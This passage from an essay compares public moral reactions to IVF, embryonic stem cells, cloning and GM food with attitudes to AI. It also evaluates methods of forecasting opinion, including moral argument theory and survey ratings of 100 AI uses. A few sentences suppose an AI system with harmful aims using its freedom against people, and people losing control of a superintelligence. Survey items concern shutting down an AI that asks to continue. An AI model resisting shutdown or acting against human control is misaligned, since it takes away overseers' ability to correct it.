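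In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned this demand into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. In November 2026 the magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Some cloning laws have the opposite problem of being too narrow. Casar has since made it a priority for the next Congress to pass a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

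Public support for such a bill is hard to judge from existing polls. Its most likely supporters are the 30% who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop until someone can evaluate safety, but they chose a pause, not a permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaign for a ban could win over many who want to slow down if it persuaded them that superintelligence is different from the chatbots they use at work.

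The November 2026 elections were the first national American elections in which AI was a prominent issue. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but AI decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures, according to *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy. The industry's campaign groups did poorly, and those that favour stricter safety rules did well. In *Transformer*'s view, the results make strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

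Candidates talked mostly about money, work and children, and much less about whether building a superintelligence would be wrong in itself. That may just reflect what voters care about. But the moralization study found that people with moral objections to AI usually express them in practical terms, so some of the anger about electricity bills may also be moral.

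## Why the three technologies fared differently, and which of them AI resembles

Most Americans accept IVF, a smaller majority accepts embryonic stem cell research, and about one in ten accepts human cloning. Which of these AI is likely to follow depends on why they fared so differently. At least seven features could explain it, and each has one of the three cases against it:

| Feature that may help acceptance | Pair of cases that supports it | Case that counts against it |
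|---|---|---|
| Somebody visibly benefits | IVF gave couples babies; cloning has given nobody anything | Stem cells: most Americans approved before the research had cured anyone |
| It works early on | IVF produced a healthy baby in 1978; nobody has cloned a person | Stem cells: acceptance was lower in 2026, after a successful diabetes trial, than in 2007 |
| People choose it privately | IVF patients decide for themselves; stem cell researchers wanted public money | Cloning: a couple would choose this privately too |
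| It harms nobody who can suffer | A five-day embryo can't feel; a cloned child might be born disabled | IVF: most people approved before anyone knew whether the children would be healthy |
| No substitute avoids the objection | Many infertile couples had no other way to have their own child before IVF; by the time of Dolly they had IVF | Stem cells: most Americans still approved after scientists learned to reprogram adult cells |
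| Buyers want it | IVF has millions of customers; cloning has almost none | Stem cells: most people approved when there was nothing to buy |
| Nobody disputes an entity's moral status | IVF need not destroy embryos; taking stem cells normally does | Cloning: the least accepted, though hardly anyone doubts that a cloned child would be a person |

Some of these features are hard to tell apart. Louise Brown was both the visible benefit of IVF and the early proof that it worked, and the demand came from couples who wanted a baby like her.

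Three cases are too few to separate seven possible causes. Three technologies can be ranked in only six orders, so ranking them by a feature that had no influence would still put IVF first, stem cells second and cloning last one time in six. With seven such features, unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one matches that order by luck is 1 − (5/6)⁷, or about 72%.

The moral status of the embryo doesn't fully explain why IVF is more widely accepted than embryonic stem cell research. The stem cell lines the American government has approved came from about 500 embryos, while American clinics store an estimated million or more frozen embryos. Many people seem to excuse the loss of embryos when the purpose is to have a child.

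Comparing individuals gives better evidence than comparing three technologies. *Religion and the public ethics of stem-cell research* (Allum, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2017) analysed 2005 surveys of 10,761 people in Europe, Canada and the United States. Region, religious attendance and personal background explained about 6% of the variation in approval of the research. Adding people's moral judgement of it raised this to 14%, while adding their belief in its benefits instead raised it to 32%. Hardly any patients had benefited by 2005, so a believable promise could partly substitute for visible beneficiaries.

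The balance between perceived benefit and moral acceptability differed between Europe and the United States. In Europe, each extra point of perceived benefit on a four-point scale went with 0.59 points more approval, and each extra point of moral acceptability with 0.13. In the United States, the figures were 0.28 and 0.30. The surveys worded these questions differently, and people who already approve of something tend to credit it with benefits. Still, if Americans and Europeans weigh the same features so differently, no single list of features will predict moral reactions everywhere.

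Allum and colleagues also report that interviewers asked Europeans to suppose scientists could get all the stem cells they needed from umbilical cords. In that case, 65% approved and 21% disapproved. Approval for using cells from embryos was 59%. Avoiding embryos therefore removed only a small part of the opposition.

### Genetically modified food as a check

People have resisted genetically modified food throughout its thirty years of use, so it is a useful check on a list drawn from reproductive medicine. USDA's *Corn planted acreage down 3% from 2025* (2026) reports that American farmers planted modified varieties on 92% of their corn acres in 2026 and herbicide-resistant varieties on 95% of their soybean acres. Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights* notes that most processed food in the United States contains at least one modified ingredient.

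Americans did not grow more comfortable with modified food. Courthouse News reports that the share who thought it was bad for their health rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. The rise was mainly among people with little scientific knowledge. Among those with a lot, the share barely changed, from 37% to 38%.

Strong commercial demand and early success didn't help. USDA's *Recent Trends in GE Adoption* shows that herbicide-tolerant soybeans went from 17% of acreage in 1997 to 68% in 2001, because they gave farmers more ways to control weeds. It also didn't help that there was no dispute over the moral status of soybeans.

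Modified food lacked a benefit that the person eating it could notice. Only 7% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2020) that it was better for their health than other food. Farmers chose the seed and manufacturers chose the ingredients, but any harm would fall on the eater. Most shoppers can also refuse it easily, because they can buy something else. Modified food therefore supports four explanations on the list: a visible beneficiary, voluntary use, who bears the harm, and the availability of a substitute.

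This kind of resistance can arise without religious backing. For *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (2023), Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof surveyed 636 Germans, 76% of whom opposed genetically modified crops for human consumption. Opponents rated religion as slightly less important in their lives than supporters did. On average, opponents agreed with 2.29 of three absolutist statements, such as one saying the crops should be banned however great the benefits. Supporters agreed with an average of 1.42 of the matching statements in favour of the crops, so some supporters also ignored consequences.

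The European Union is now trying something like a substitute. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted easier rules for some gene-edited plants. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that regulators will treat a plant as conventional if ordinary breeding could have produced the same changes. Plants with more extensive changes and those engineered to tolerate herbicides will stay under the old rules. The new rules won't apply for about two years, so nobody knows yet whether shoppers will accept the distinction.

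American shoppers could fairly complain that they had no say over genetically modified ingredients and saw no benefit from them. Many people could say the same about AI. But Bailey chose technologies that people had accepted, and choosing one because people resisted it biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Four cases are also still too few to separate seven causes. Modified food does show that wide use and eager producers don't guarantee acceptance.

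### Six uses of AI

People judge some uses of AI very differently from others. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses. Each participant rated 12 of them on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7. Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons scored lowest, at 1.31. Participants also marked whether each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability.

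These five qualities predicted 91% of the variation between the average ratings, compared with 70% for risk and benefit alone. The 91% figure is inflated, because someone who dislikes a use is likely to report more faults in it. When the researchers gave equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the figure fell to 47%. Even so, the result suggests that the list of seven features is incomplete. In 1978, Gallup's interviewers gave respondents "not natural" as the reason to oppose IVF, and unnaturalness still counts against some uses of AI.

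| Use of AI | Closest reproductive case | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Medical AI | IVF | A hospital may use it without the patient choosing it |
| Companions and romantic partners | IVF | No healthy child appears to reassure everyone else |
| AI art | Embryonic stem cells | Artists can protest, and can lose their income |
| Automated work | IVF, for the person using it | Somebody else may lose a job |
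| Weapons | Reproductive cloning | Armies want them |
| Superintelligence | Reproductive cloning | Companies are trying to build it, and it could harm everyone |

Medical AI has the best chance of becoming accepted as IVF did, because people can see a patient recover just as they can see a baby born through IVF. But an IVF patient knows which doctor is responsible for her treatment, while a patient treated by AI may not know who is responsible. Eriksson and colleagues cite research in which people accepted AI more readily for administrative and supporting tasks in health care than for diagnosing and treating patients by itself.

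Adults choose AI companions in private, as they choose IVF, but the public reacts to them more as it did to cloning. Of the participants who rated a romantic relationship with an AI robot, 97% called it unnatural, the highest figure for any use. If people hide these relationships, as couples once hid donor insemination, their friends won't find out whether the relationships make them happy.

Many critics of AI art object that developers trained the systems on artists' work without permission, much as opponents of stem cell research object to taking cells from embryos. A system trained only on licensed work would be like reprogrammed cells. The European result for umbilical cords suggests that such a system would win over fewer critics than its makers might hope. It would also compete with artists just as much.

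Automation resembles IVF for the person relieved of a dull task. In the survey, 87% of those who rated the use of AI for tedious tasks saw a benefit in it, more than for any other use. But automation may take someone else's job, and IVF caused no similar loss to other couples. For the person who loses the job, modified food is the better comparison, because somebody else made the choice. People also object to AI in particular jobs. *Why (not) use AI* (2025) found that the two least accepted uses were an AI primary school teacher and an AI lawyer, and that people reasoned from rules most often when judging these two.

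Autonomous weapons resemble cloning because people may still object to them even if they perform better. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measures this kind of opposition by asking whether people agree, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone who agrees would presumably still object to a weapon that killed fewer civilians. But unlike cloning, autonomous weapons are useful to armies and might win a battle as soon as next year. Armies can also buy them even if most voters dislike them.

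Superintelligence resembles human cloning in that people are rejecting it before anyone has made it. But cloning a person requires placing the cloned embryo in a womb, which is an obvious step for a law to forbid. Developers may move toward superintelligence by improving systems that people already use, so legislators would have no equally obvious step to forbid.

### Where AI differs from all three

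People who disapprove of IVF can avoid using it, but nobody can opt out of a labour market or a war that AI has changed. This may limit how much familiarity reassures people. Eriksson and colleagues found that participants with experience of a particular use rated it as more acceptable. The typical correlation between experience and acceptability was 0.34 for personal uses, which people mostly choose, and 0.21 for uses by organisations, which they often don't. As with IVF, part of both correlations probably arises because people who already approve of a use are more likely to try it.

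AI also changes within months. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If that continued for eight years, the time between Warnock's appointment and the 1990 Act, the same performance would need about 1,600 times less computation. IVF has had the same purpose since 1978, so familiarity with it stayed relevant, whereas familiarity with a chatbot from two years ago is a much poorer guide to the systems that came after it.

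*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) describes a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma. People can steer a technology most easily when it is new, which is also when they know least about its effects. IVF went through that stage once, but each large advance in AI may bring part of it back.

National rivalry makes AI harder to refuse. Barnett compares a country that broke a worldwide ban on AI to a tax haven, which profits because other countries keep their taxes high. No country became rich or powerful by permitting human cloning. Genetically modified crops are a partial counterexample, because Europe kept refusing them while American farmers planted them. Europe's refusal lasted even after the German company BASF moved its crop research to the United States in 2012. When the European Parliament relaxed some rules in 2026, the member in charge of the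 bill gave competitiveness as one of the reasons. Rivalry may therefore take decades to weaken a refusal, though a government that feared losing a war would probably change its position much sooner.

The last difference is that some harm from AI may be impossible to undo. Doctors tried IVF one pregnancy at a time, and could have stopped if the first children had been badly injured. A hospital can withdraw a faulty AI diagnostic system. But if people lost control of a superintelligence, public outrage afterwards might change nothing. A smaller accident could still turn public opinion against AI. Germany had used nuclear power for decades before the Fukushima accident in 2011. Barnett notes that after the accident, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium that became part of a permanent phase-out.

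### The embryo and the AI system

Some people think AI systems may come to have moral status. Lycan (1985), in *Abortion and the Civil Rights of Machines*, approached abortion partly by considering robots. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, quotes Lycan's claim that artificial humans who were as clearly persons as we are would have "moral rights of exactly the same sort we have". If Lycan is right, something can be a person without human parents or human genes. But human genes might still be enough to make an embryo a person, so his claim doesn't settle the argument about abortion.

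The best reason to compare the embryo and AI disputes is that both are about entities whose status reasonable people disagree about. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) calls personhood debatable when it is reasonable to think that something deserves the same consideration as a human being, and also reasonable to think it deserves far less. Many people would say the embryo fits this description. Philosophers are also divided about AI. In a survey cited in *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict*, 39% thought future AI systems could be conscious and 27% thought this implausible.

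People also make both embryos and AI systems deliberately and for their own purposes. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that makers would owe such an AI duties like those of a parent to a child, and that they should avoid designing systems whose moral status is unclear. The Southern Baptists' advice to limit the number of embryos is similar, since it means creating fewer entities whose status is disputed. Fertility clinics and AI companies both have a financial reason to prefer the view that what they make has no rights.

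The parallel between embryos and AI is limited because the moral claims made for them rest on different grounds. Defenders of a five-day embryo appeal to its humanity and to what it will become, since almost nobody thinks it has experiences. The case for an AI system would rest on what it can already do or feel. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that even a system that felt nothing could in principle be a person in the political sense used by the philosopher John Rawls, if it had a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. An embryo has neither. Someone can therefore consistently favor protecting embryos and deny rights to AI, as the Vatican does, or do the reverse, so people need not divide over AI as they do over abortion.

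An AI system can also ask for rights and form a bond with its user, which an embryo can't. This could make the dispute over AI more intense, but what a system says about itself is poor evidence of whether it has feelings. In 1960 the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed teaching a robot English, teaching it not to lie, and then asking whether it was a person. Today's systems, however, learn from human writing, so a system might say it has feelings simply because people say they do.

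The most serious difference is how much harm a mistake could do. The Vatican's rule that the embryo should be protected in cases of doubt prevents some research and some births. Applying the same rule to AI could be far more dangerous, because a system with harmful aims might use its freedom against people. This objection applies much more strongly to giving AI systems autonomy than to forbidding cruelty to them.

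Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status* (2025) argues that it is premature to spend important resources on the question while AI is already causing harms such as bias and disinformation. That may be right about money, but waiting also has drawbacks, as Alabama's clinics found when a court ruled on a question that politicians had left open.

For now, most people seem willing to give AI systems courtesy but not a right to exist. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, constantly insulting a voice assistant scored 2.82, well on the unacceptable side of the scale. Shutting down a system that claimed to be conscious and asked to continue scored 5.24, and deleting a companion that asked not to be "killed" scored 4.75. The Warnock Committee similarly gave the embryo some protection, but not as much as a person has. However, participants might answer differently if they believed a system's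 claim to be conscious.

People might also care more about some AI systems than others. *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict* predicts that people will worry about their own AI companions and overlook the many systems working out of sight, just as they love their pets and ignore factory farms. The Alabama case concerned embryos that a clinic had lost by accident, though patients choose to discard far more. A legal fight over AI could start similarly, if a company deleted a companion that somebody loved.

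## How moral reaction can be forecast

The simplest way to forecast opinion is to draw a straight line through old polls and extend it. Doing this in 2018 with Gallup's American polls would have predicted much more acceptance of embryonic stem cell research and human cloning than Gallup found in 2026.

### Extending a straight line

Acceptance of stem cell research rose from 52% in 2002 to 66% in 2018, an average of 0.875 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 73% in 2026. Gallup found that acceptance of human cloning rose from 7% in 2001 to 16% in 2018, an average of about 0.53 points a year. At that rate, it would reach about 20% in 2026.

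| Practice | Line from first reading to 2018 | Line fitted to every reading up to 2018 | No change after 2018 | Actual 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cell research | 73% | 68% | 66% | 59% |
| Human cloning | 20% | 19% | 16% | 9% |

Part of the error comes from ending the line in 2018, when acceptance was unusually high. Fitting a line to all the readings gives that year less influence, but the forecasts are still 9 or 10 points too high. Assuming no change after 2018 would have been more accurate than either line.

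The method would have looked good at the time, though. A line drawn from 2002 through 2010, when acceptance of stem cell research was 59%, predicts 66% for 2018, exactly what Gallup found. For cloning, the same method gives 11%, which is 5 points too low. A trend line doesn't explain why opinion is changing, so a forecaster can't use it to tell when the change will stop.

### Moral argument theory

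Moral argument theory suggests why opinion might move in one direction for decades. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, start from the idea that people sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty carry weight with almost everyone, while those about loyalty, authority and purity do so mainly with conservatives. So an opinion that is easy to defend on grounds of harm, fairness or liberty should gain supporters over time.

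The researchers call the difference between the two sides the argument advantage. To measure it, they ask people a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. From a list that includes "someone acts unfairly", each person then ticks the arguments that justify their own answer and the arguments they would expect from the other side. For each argument about harm, fairness or liberty, the researchers subtract the share of people who ticked it for "no" from the share who ticked it for "yes". The average of these differences is the argument advantage of "yes", on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, if 60% ticked harm for "yes" and 30% for "no", and the shares were 50% and 40% for fairness and 70% and 20% for liberty, the advantage would be (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.3.

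People agree about these arguments far more than they agree about the issues. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (2021) compared ratings from 568 Americans on 98 questions. Liberals and conservatives gave nearly the same ratings, as did men and women, and younger and older people.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, model how the argument advantage could spread an opinion. In the model, moral liberals respond only to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while moral conservatives respond equally to every kind of argument. A conservative who hears an argument for the other side switches to it with probability *s*, regardless of which side has the advantage. A liberal switches to the side with the advantage with the same probability, but leaves it with the lower probability (1 − *a*)*s*,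 where *a* is the size of the advantage.

Suppose that *s* is 0.5, *a* is 0.4 and both groups begin evenly split. In each round, one person in ten hears an argument from someone chosen at random. Among 2,000 liberals, 1,000 reject the better-supported opinion. Fifty of them hear an argument for it, and 25 switch. Of the 1,000 who hold it, 50 hear an argument against it, but only 15 give it up. The opinion gains ten liberals, or half a percentage point. Among 2,000 conservatives, 25 switch in each direction, so their split stays even.

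In the next round, however, slightly more of the arguments conservatives hear favour the better-supported opinion, because more liberals now hold it. The share of conservatives who hold it grows by *dsq*(*l* − *c*), where *d* is the chance of hearing an argument, *q* is the proportion of liberals in the population, and *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion. Conservatives therefore follow liberals after a delay.

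Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that liberals and conservatives differ in which moral arguments sway them. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness could sway both liberals and conservatives, and arguments about authority, loyalty and purity could sway conservatives. Earlier experiments had mixed results.

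### How well it fits the past

The theory fits past American polls well. Nautilus reports that the researchers tested it on 74 moral issues polled between 1972 and 2016, and that the speed of change depended largely on how much better one side could appeal to care and fairness. Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trends on 35 policies, which means the advantage accounted for about 62% of the variation. For example, allowing abortion whenever the woman wants it has an argument advantage, and support for it rose from 35% in 1978 to 52% in 2018. Removing books about homosexuality from libraries has a disadvantage, and support fell from 40% in 1974 to 14% in 2018.

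But the researchers collected the argument ratings near the end of this period, when it was clear which side was gaining. People asked about gay marriage today have heard campaigners call it a matter of fairness for years. If people had rated the arguments in 1975, they might have chosen different ones. Opponents of an opinion rate the arguments much as its supporters do, so the ratings don't just reflect which side people are on. But both sides may have learned which arguments were winning. A forecast made before the results are known avoids this problem.

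### The forecast made before the data

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson registered such a forecast for the 2020 General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. They forecast 102 opinions using log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of people who hold the opinion. In each period the log odds change by α + β × (argument advantage). From polls up to 2018 they estimated α as 0.00 and β as 0.24, so the share of people who hold an opinion with no argument advantage should stay the same.

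Using log odds keeps predicted support between 0 and 100% and makes it change fastest when the public is evenly divided. Adding 0.4 to the log odds raises support from 50% to 60%, but from 10% to only 14%. Approval of human cloning would therefore rise slowly at first, even if it had a clear argument advantage.

The pandemic delayed the survey until the winter of 2020–21, so the researchers adjusted the forecast to 2021. The survey covered 60 of the 102 opinions. The success criterion, set in advance, was to beat a forecast of no change. The researchers reported average squared errors, and taking the square root gives a typical miss in percentage points:

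| Method | 2010 to 2018, worked out afterwards | 2018 to 2021, registered in advance | 2018 to 2021, without 14 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument advantage | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Continuing past trends | 5.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| No change | 6.7 | 5.7 | 4.6 |

The theory passed its test, but only by about a quarter of a point, and did no better than trend lines. It correctly predicted the direction of change for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for trend lines and 50% for guessing. It explained only 13% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

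Conditions were unusually bad for forecasting. The survey had changed from interviews at home to an online questionnaire, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%. Large protests had followed the murder of George Floyd, and a mob had attacked the Capitol in January 2021. When the researchers left out 14 questions about race, the police, and whether racists and supporters of a military coup should have free speech, the theory predicted the right direction for 76% of the remaining opinions and beat the trend lines. But they chose to leave those questions out after seeing the results, and a forecaster can't know in advance which questions to drop. For AI, events such as accidents may matter more than anything else.

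### A test in 94 societies

Strimling and colleagues compared argument advantage with changes in opinion on 33 moral questions in 94 societies. They measured argument advantage by having 965 people in Greece and the United States rate arguments, and the ratings from the two countries were very similar. In the analyses they planned in advance, the correlation was 0.87 for ten questions from one set of surveys and 0.54 for 15 from another. Across all the data, it was 0.63. Opinion also moved faster in societies where people relied more on harm and fairness.

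A correlation of 0.63 leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained, and the 33 questions amount to fewer than 33 separate tests, since three concern abortion and two concern homosexuality. The theory failed most clearly on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Arguments about harm and fairness strongly favoured equal rights, but support fell. The researchers suggest that it fell because the number of migrants grew and people worried about the consequences. The theory assumes that the arguments and the situation stay fixed, which is a serious drawback for forecasting opinion about AI, since the technology changes every few months.

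### Cloning, stem cells and the recent falls

No published test shows whether the theory would have predicted views of stem cells or cloning better than the straight-line forecast. None of the 21 topics in the 2021 test was cloning, stem cells or IVF, and none of the 33 global questions was about them.

Measuring the argument advantage for stem cell research and cloning would take only about 100 people per question, but the result is hard to guess. Supporters of stem cell research say it could relieve suffering, while opponents say that researchers kill embryos, and both are arguments about harm. Supporters of cloning can appeal to the freedom to have a child, and opponents can point to the risk of injuring that child.

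A fixed advantage could not explain why acceptance of cloning rose until 2018 and then fell, whatever the ratings showed. The researchers expect events to temporarily move opinion away from its trend, but no single event obviously explains this fall. The American government paused its review of stem cell lines in January 2026, after acceptance of human cloning had already dropped to 8%.

A change in the public's general moral outlook may be part of the explanation. The Survey Center on American Life's *Americans’ Moral Standards Have Become More Definitive* (2025) reports that 44% of Americans believed in clear and absolute standards of right and wrong in 2024, up from a third just over a decade earlier. Conservatives were much more likely than liberals to believe in them. If this means that fewer people are moral liberals, *q* in the model has fallen. A lower *q* slows the spread of the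 better-supported opinion but doesn't reverse it, so the theory still couldn't explain a sustained decline without another factor.

In 2022, the Institute for Futures Studies' *The triumph of secular individualism* quoted Strimling as saying that "almost all moral issues are moving in the liberal direction". Acceptance of birth control and gambling fell to record lows in Gallup's 2026 poll, which fits this claim poorly, although one poll is weak evidence about a theory of long-term change. The registered forecasts run to 2030, so later surveys will be a better test.

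### Predicting how people rate 100 uses of AI

Eriksson and colleagues took on an easier task in their study of AI, explaining why people accept some uses more than others at a single point in time. They fitted a formula based on the five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability) to 99 of the 100 uses, then used it to predict the remaining use's average rating on the survey's scale from 1 to 7. They repeated this for every use, and the predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average ratings.

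The share fell to 46.6% in the stricter check, which gave equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The two groups largely agreed about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69), but hardly at all about which were beneficial (0.20). Perceived benefit had the largest weight in the formula for personal uses. Much of the 91.4% may therefore reflect people seeing benefits in uses they already liked.

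For 20 ways of treating an AI system, the published formula is:

*rating* = 6.44 − 2.01 × *risk* + 0.26 × *benefit* − 2.73 × *dishonesty* − 2.74 × *unnaturalness* − 0.81 × *reduced accountability*

The value for each quality is the share of people who ticked it. For shutting down an AI system that says it is conscious and asks to continue, the calculation is 6.44 − 2.01(0.29) + 0.26(0.39) − 2.73(0.17) − 2.74(0.38) − 0.81(0.24) = 4.26.

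| Treatment of an AI system | Risk | Benefit | Dishonesty | Unnaturalness | Reduced accountability | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking an assistant | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 6.04 | 6.01 |
| Feeding it false data to bias its results | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 1.56 | 1.50 |
| Shutting it down although it claims to be conscious | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 4.26 | 5.24 |

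The close matches for thanking and false data are weak evidence that the formula can predict new ratings, because the researchers chose its six numbers to fit the ratings of these same 20 treatments.

The formula's error on shutdown is more informative. People rated shutdown almost a full point more acceptable than the formula predicts. The formula also underestimates how acceptable people find deleting a companion that asks not to be "killed", predicting 4.20 when the actual rating was 4.75. It overestimates the acceptability of constantly insulting a voice assistant, predicting 3.86 when the actual rating was 2.82. People seem to care about something the five qualities leave out. In the 2026 version of the study, Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people reject deception and coercion as bad behaviour in themselves, but see ending an AI system as a legitimate use of human control. This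 explanation fits the shutdown rating, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

### Why today's ratings don't forecast tomorrow's

The same people scored the five qualities and gave the ratings in one sitting. Forecasting a 2030 rating with the formula would require knowing how risky or beneficial people will find that use in 2030, which is most of what the forecast was supposed to provide.

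In the survey, 94% of respondents called a car that drives with nobody aboard risky, 35% saw a benefit, and the average acceptability rating was 3.43. The formula for personal uses gives 3.35. If the share calling it risky halved and the share seeing a benefit doubled, the formula would give 4.79, which is well within the acceptable range. This conditional forecast is useful, but the survey does not show whether either change will happen. The weights also come from comparing different uses in one year, so a use that becomes less risky may not gain acceptance at the rate the comparison suggests.

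Opinion about a single use can also reverse. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey of how people use AI to solve problems. The share of respondents who considered it cheating to use AI for an academic thesis fell from 66.7% to 38.9%, then rose to 69.6%. These percentages are consistent with only about 20 respondents in each wave. If so, chance could explain a lot of the swing. Still, a forecaster who had seen only the first two waves would have predicted growing acceptance.

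The weights may not apply in other countries either. *Conditional Values* (2026) examined which factors were associated with favourable views of AI in 24 national samples. Optimism about science was the most consistent factor. The associations with other values, including support for personal choice, varied by setting.

### Experiments on technologies that don't exist yet

Another approach, which Rahwan and colleagues call "science fiction science", is to let people experience a future technology before anyone has built it. Researchers describe or simulate the technology, vary one feature at random, and record what participants choose as well as what they say. If two groups see the same machine under different rules, any difference in their behaviour beyond chance must come from the rules. An ordinary poll can't separate causes this way.

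The simplest version is a written description, which Rahwan and colleagues used to study how a driverless car should behave when a crash is unavoidable. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they wanted a car that put its passengers first. A later online version collected over 40 million decisions from around the world, and other researchers have since put participants in virtual reality. Experimenters studied obedience to a robot boss by having a hidden person control its decisions while it blinked and turned its head automatically.

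These experiments can produce wrong forecasts even when researchers run them well. People are poor at predicting their own feelings, especially in a world they have never seen. The technology may also turn out differently than expected. About 20 years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but the field did not develop that way. And society may change in the meantime, as it did when the pandemic made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

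The 1969 Harris poll on test-tube babies, taken nine years before the first IVF birth, was a crude attempt of the same kind. Respondents were judging a description of a laboratory procedure, so their answers probably didn't reflect how they would react to photographs of a healthy baby.

Rahwan and colleagues advise researchers to choose technologies that already have a working prototype, effects that appear quickly, and changes of moderate size. They list IVF among past technologies of suitable size. For AI, they recommend studying narrow uses such as medical triage over scenarios in which AI transforms civilisation. This advice is sensible, but it excludes superintelligence, where a forecast would be most valuable. They also justify the driverless car experiments by their influence on policy, without showing that participants correctly predicted how they would behave once the cars arrived.

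### Five forecasts about AI

None of these methods can yet reliably forecast opinion about AI in 2030, but we can still make forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. The chances in this table are judgements. Forecasts that depend on a repeated question or a new study count only if someone asks the question again or does the study. The last four columns show, for each of the four readings, whether someone who holds it should expect the forecast to come true.

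| Forecast | Chance | Resistance fades with use | Early objectors saw real dangers | Institutions settle disputes | Some refusals last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Pew's 2030 survey, 44–60% of Americans will be more concerned than excited about AI (52% in 2026) | 60% | No, lower | Either | Yes, unless Congress regulates AI | Either |
| In a repeat of the 100-use survey by the end of 2030, a romantic relationship with a voice or text AI will rate below 3 (2.11 in the original) | 80% | No, if many people try it | Either | Either | Yes |
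| The first study published by the end of 2030 that follows at least 1,000 users of AI companions for a year will find that heavier use leads to less time with friends | 50% | No | Yes | Either | Either |
| If a law requiring independent safety tests of powerful AI takes effect in the United States by the end of 2028, the share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good will be at least five points lower in the second May poll after that than in the last one before | 30% | Yes, with or without the law | Either | Yes | Either |
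| If Quinnipiac repeats its 2026 question in 2030, at least 25% will want companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety (30% in 2026) | 60% | No | Either | No, if trusted evaluators exist | Yes |

The forecast range for Pew's survey allows a change of eight points in either direction. Both four-year changes so far were larger, at 13 and 14 points, but nearly all of that came in the year ChatGPT spread. Another event with that much effect could easily make the forecast wrong.

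Of those who rated using AI for romantic relationships, 91% called it unnatural. Under the published weights for personal uses, the rating would rise to 3 if that share fell to about 35%, or if the share who see a benefit rose from 23% to 56%, with nothing else changed. Moral argument theory provides the best reason to expect such a shift. Calling something unnatural is close to making an argument about purity, while defenders can appeal to liberty. Acceptance of homosexuality grew quickly when the arguments were divided in a similar way. Only about 70 people rated each use, so a change of less than half a point could be chance.

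Of the five forecasts, only the study of AI companions tests whether the critics were right about a harm, while the other four concern only opinion. The researchers would have to measure each person's friendships before and after they start using a companion, because lonely people may be more likely to seek one out.

A fall in Gallup's figure after a new law would be weak evidence that the law caused it, because the figure fell from 40% to 31% between 2023 and 2025, and then returned to 39%, without any such law. The case that institutions improve opinion would be stronger if opinion improved most among people who knew about the law, and weaker if it improved just as much in countries that had passed no such law.

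Most opponents of AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* said that proof of safety and benefit would not change their minds. But the 30% who chose Quinnipiac's option on stopping development were asking for a pause until someone could evaluate safety. If independent evaluators are working by 2030 and that share still hasn't fallen, many of these people probably wanted more than an evaluation.
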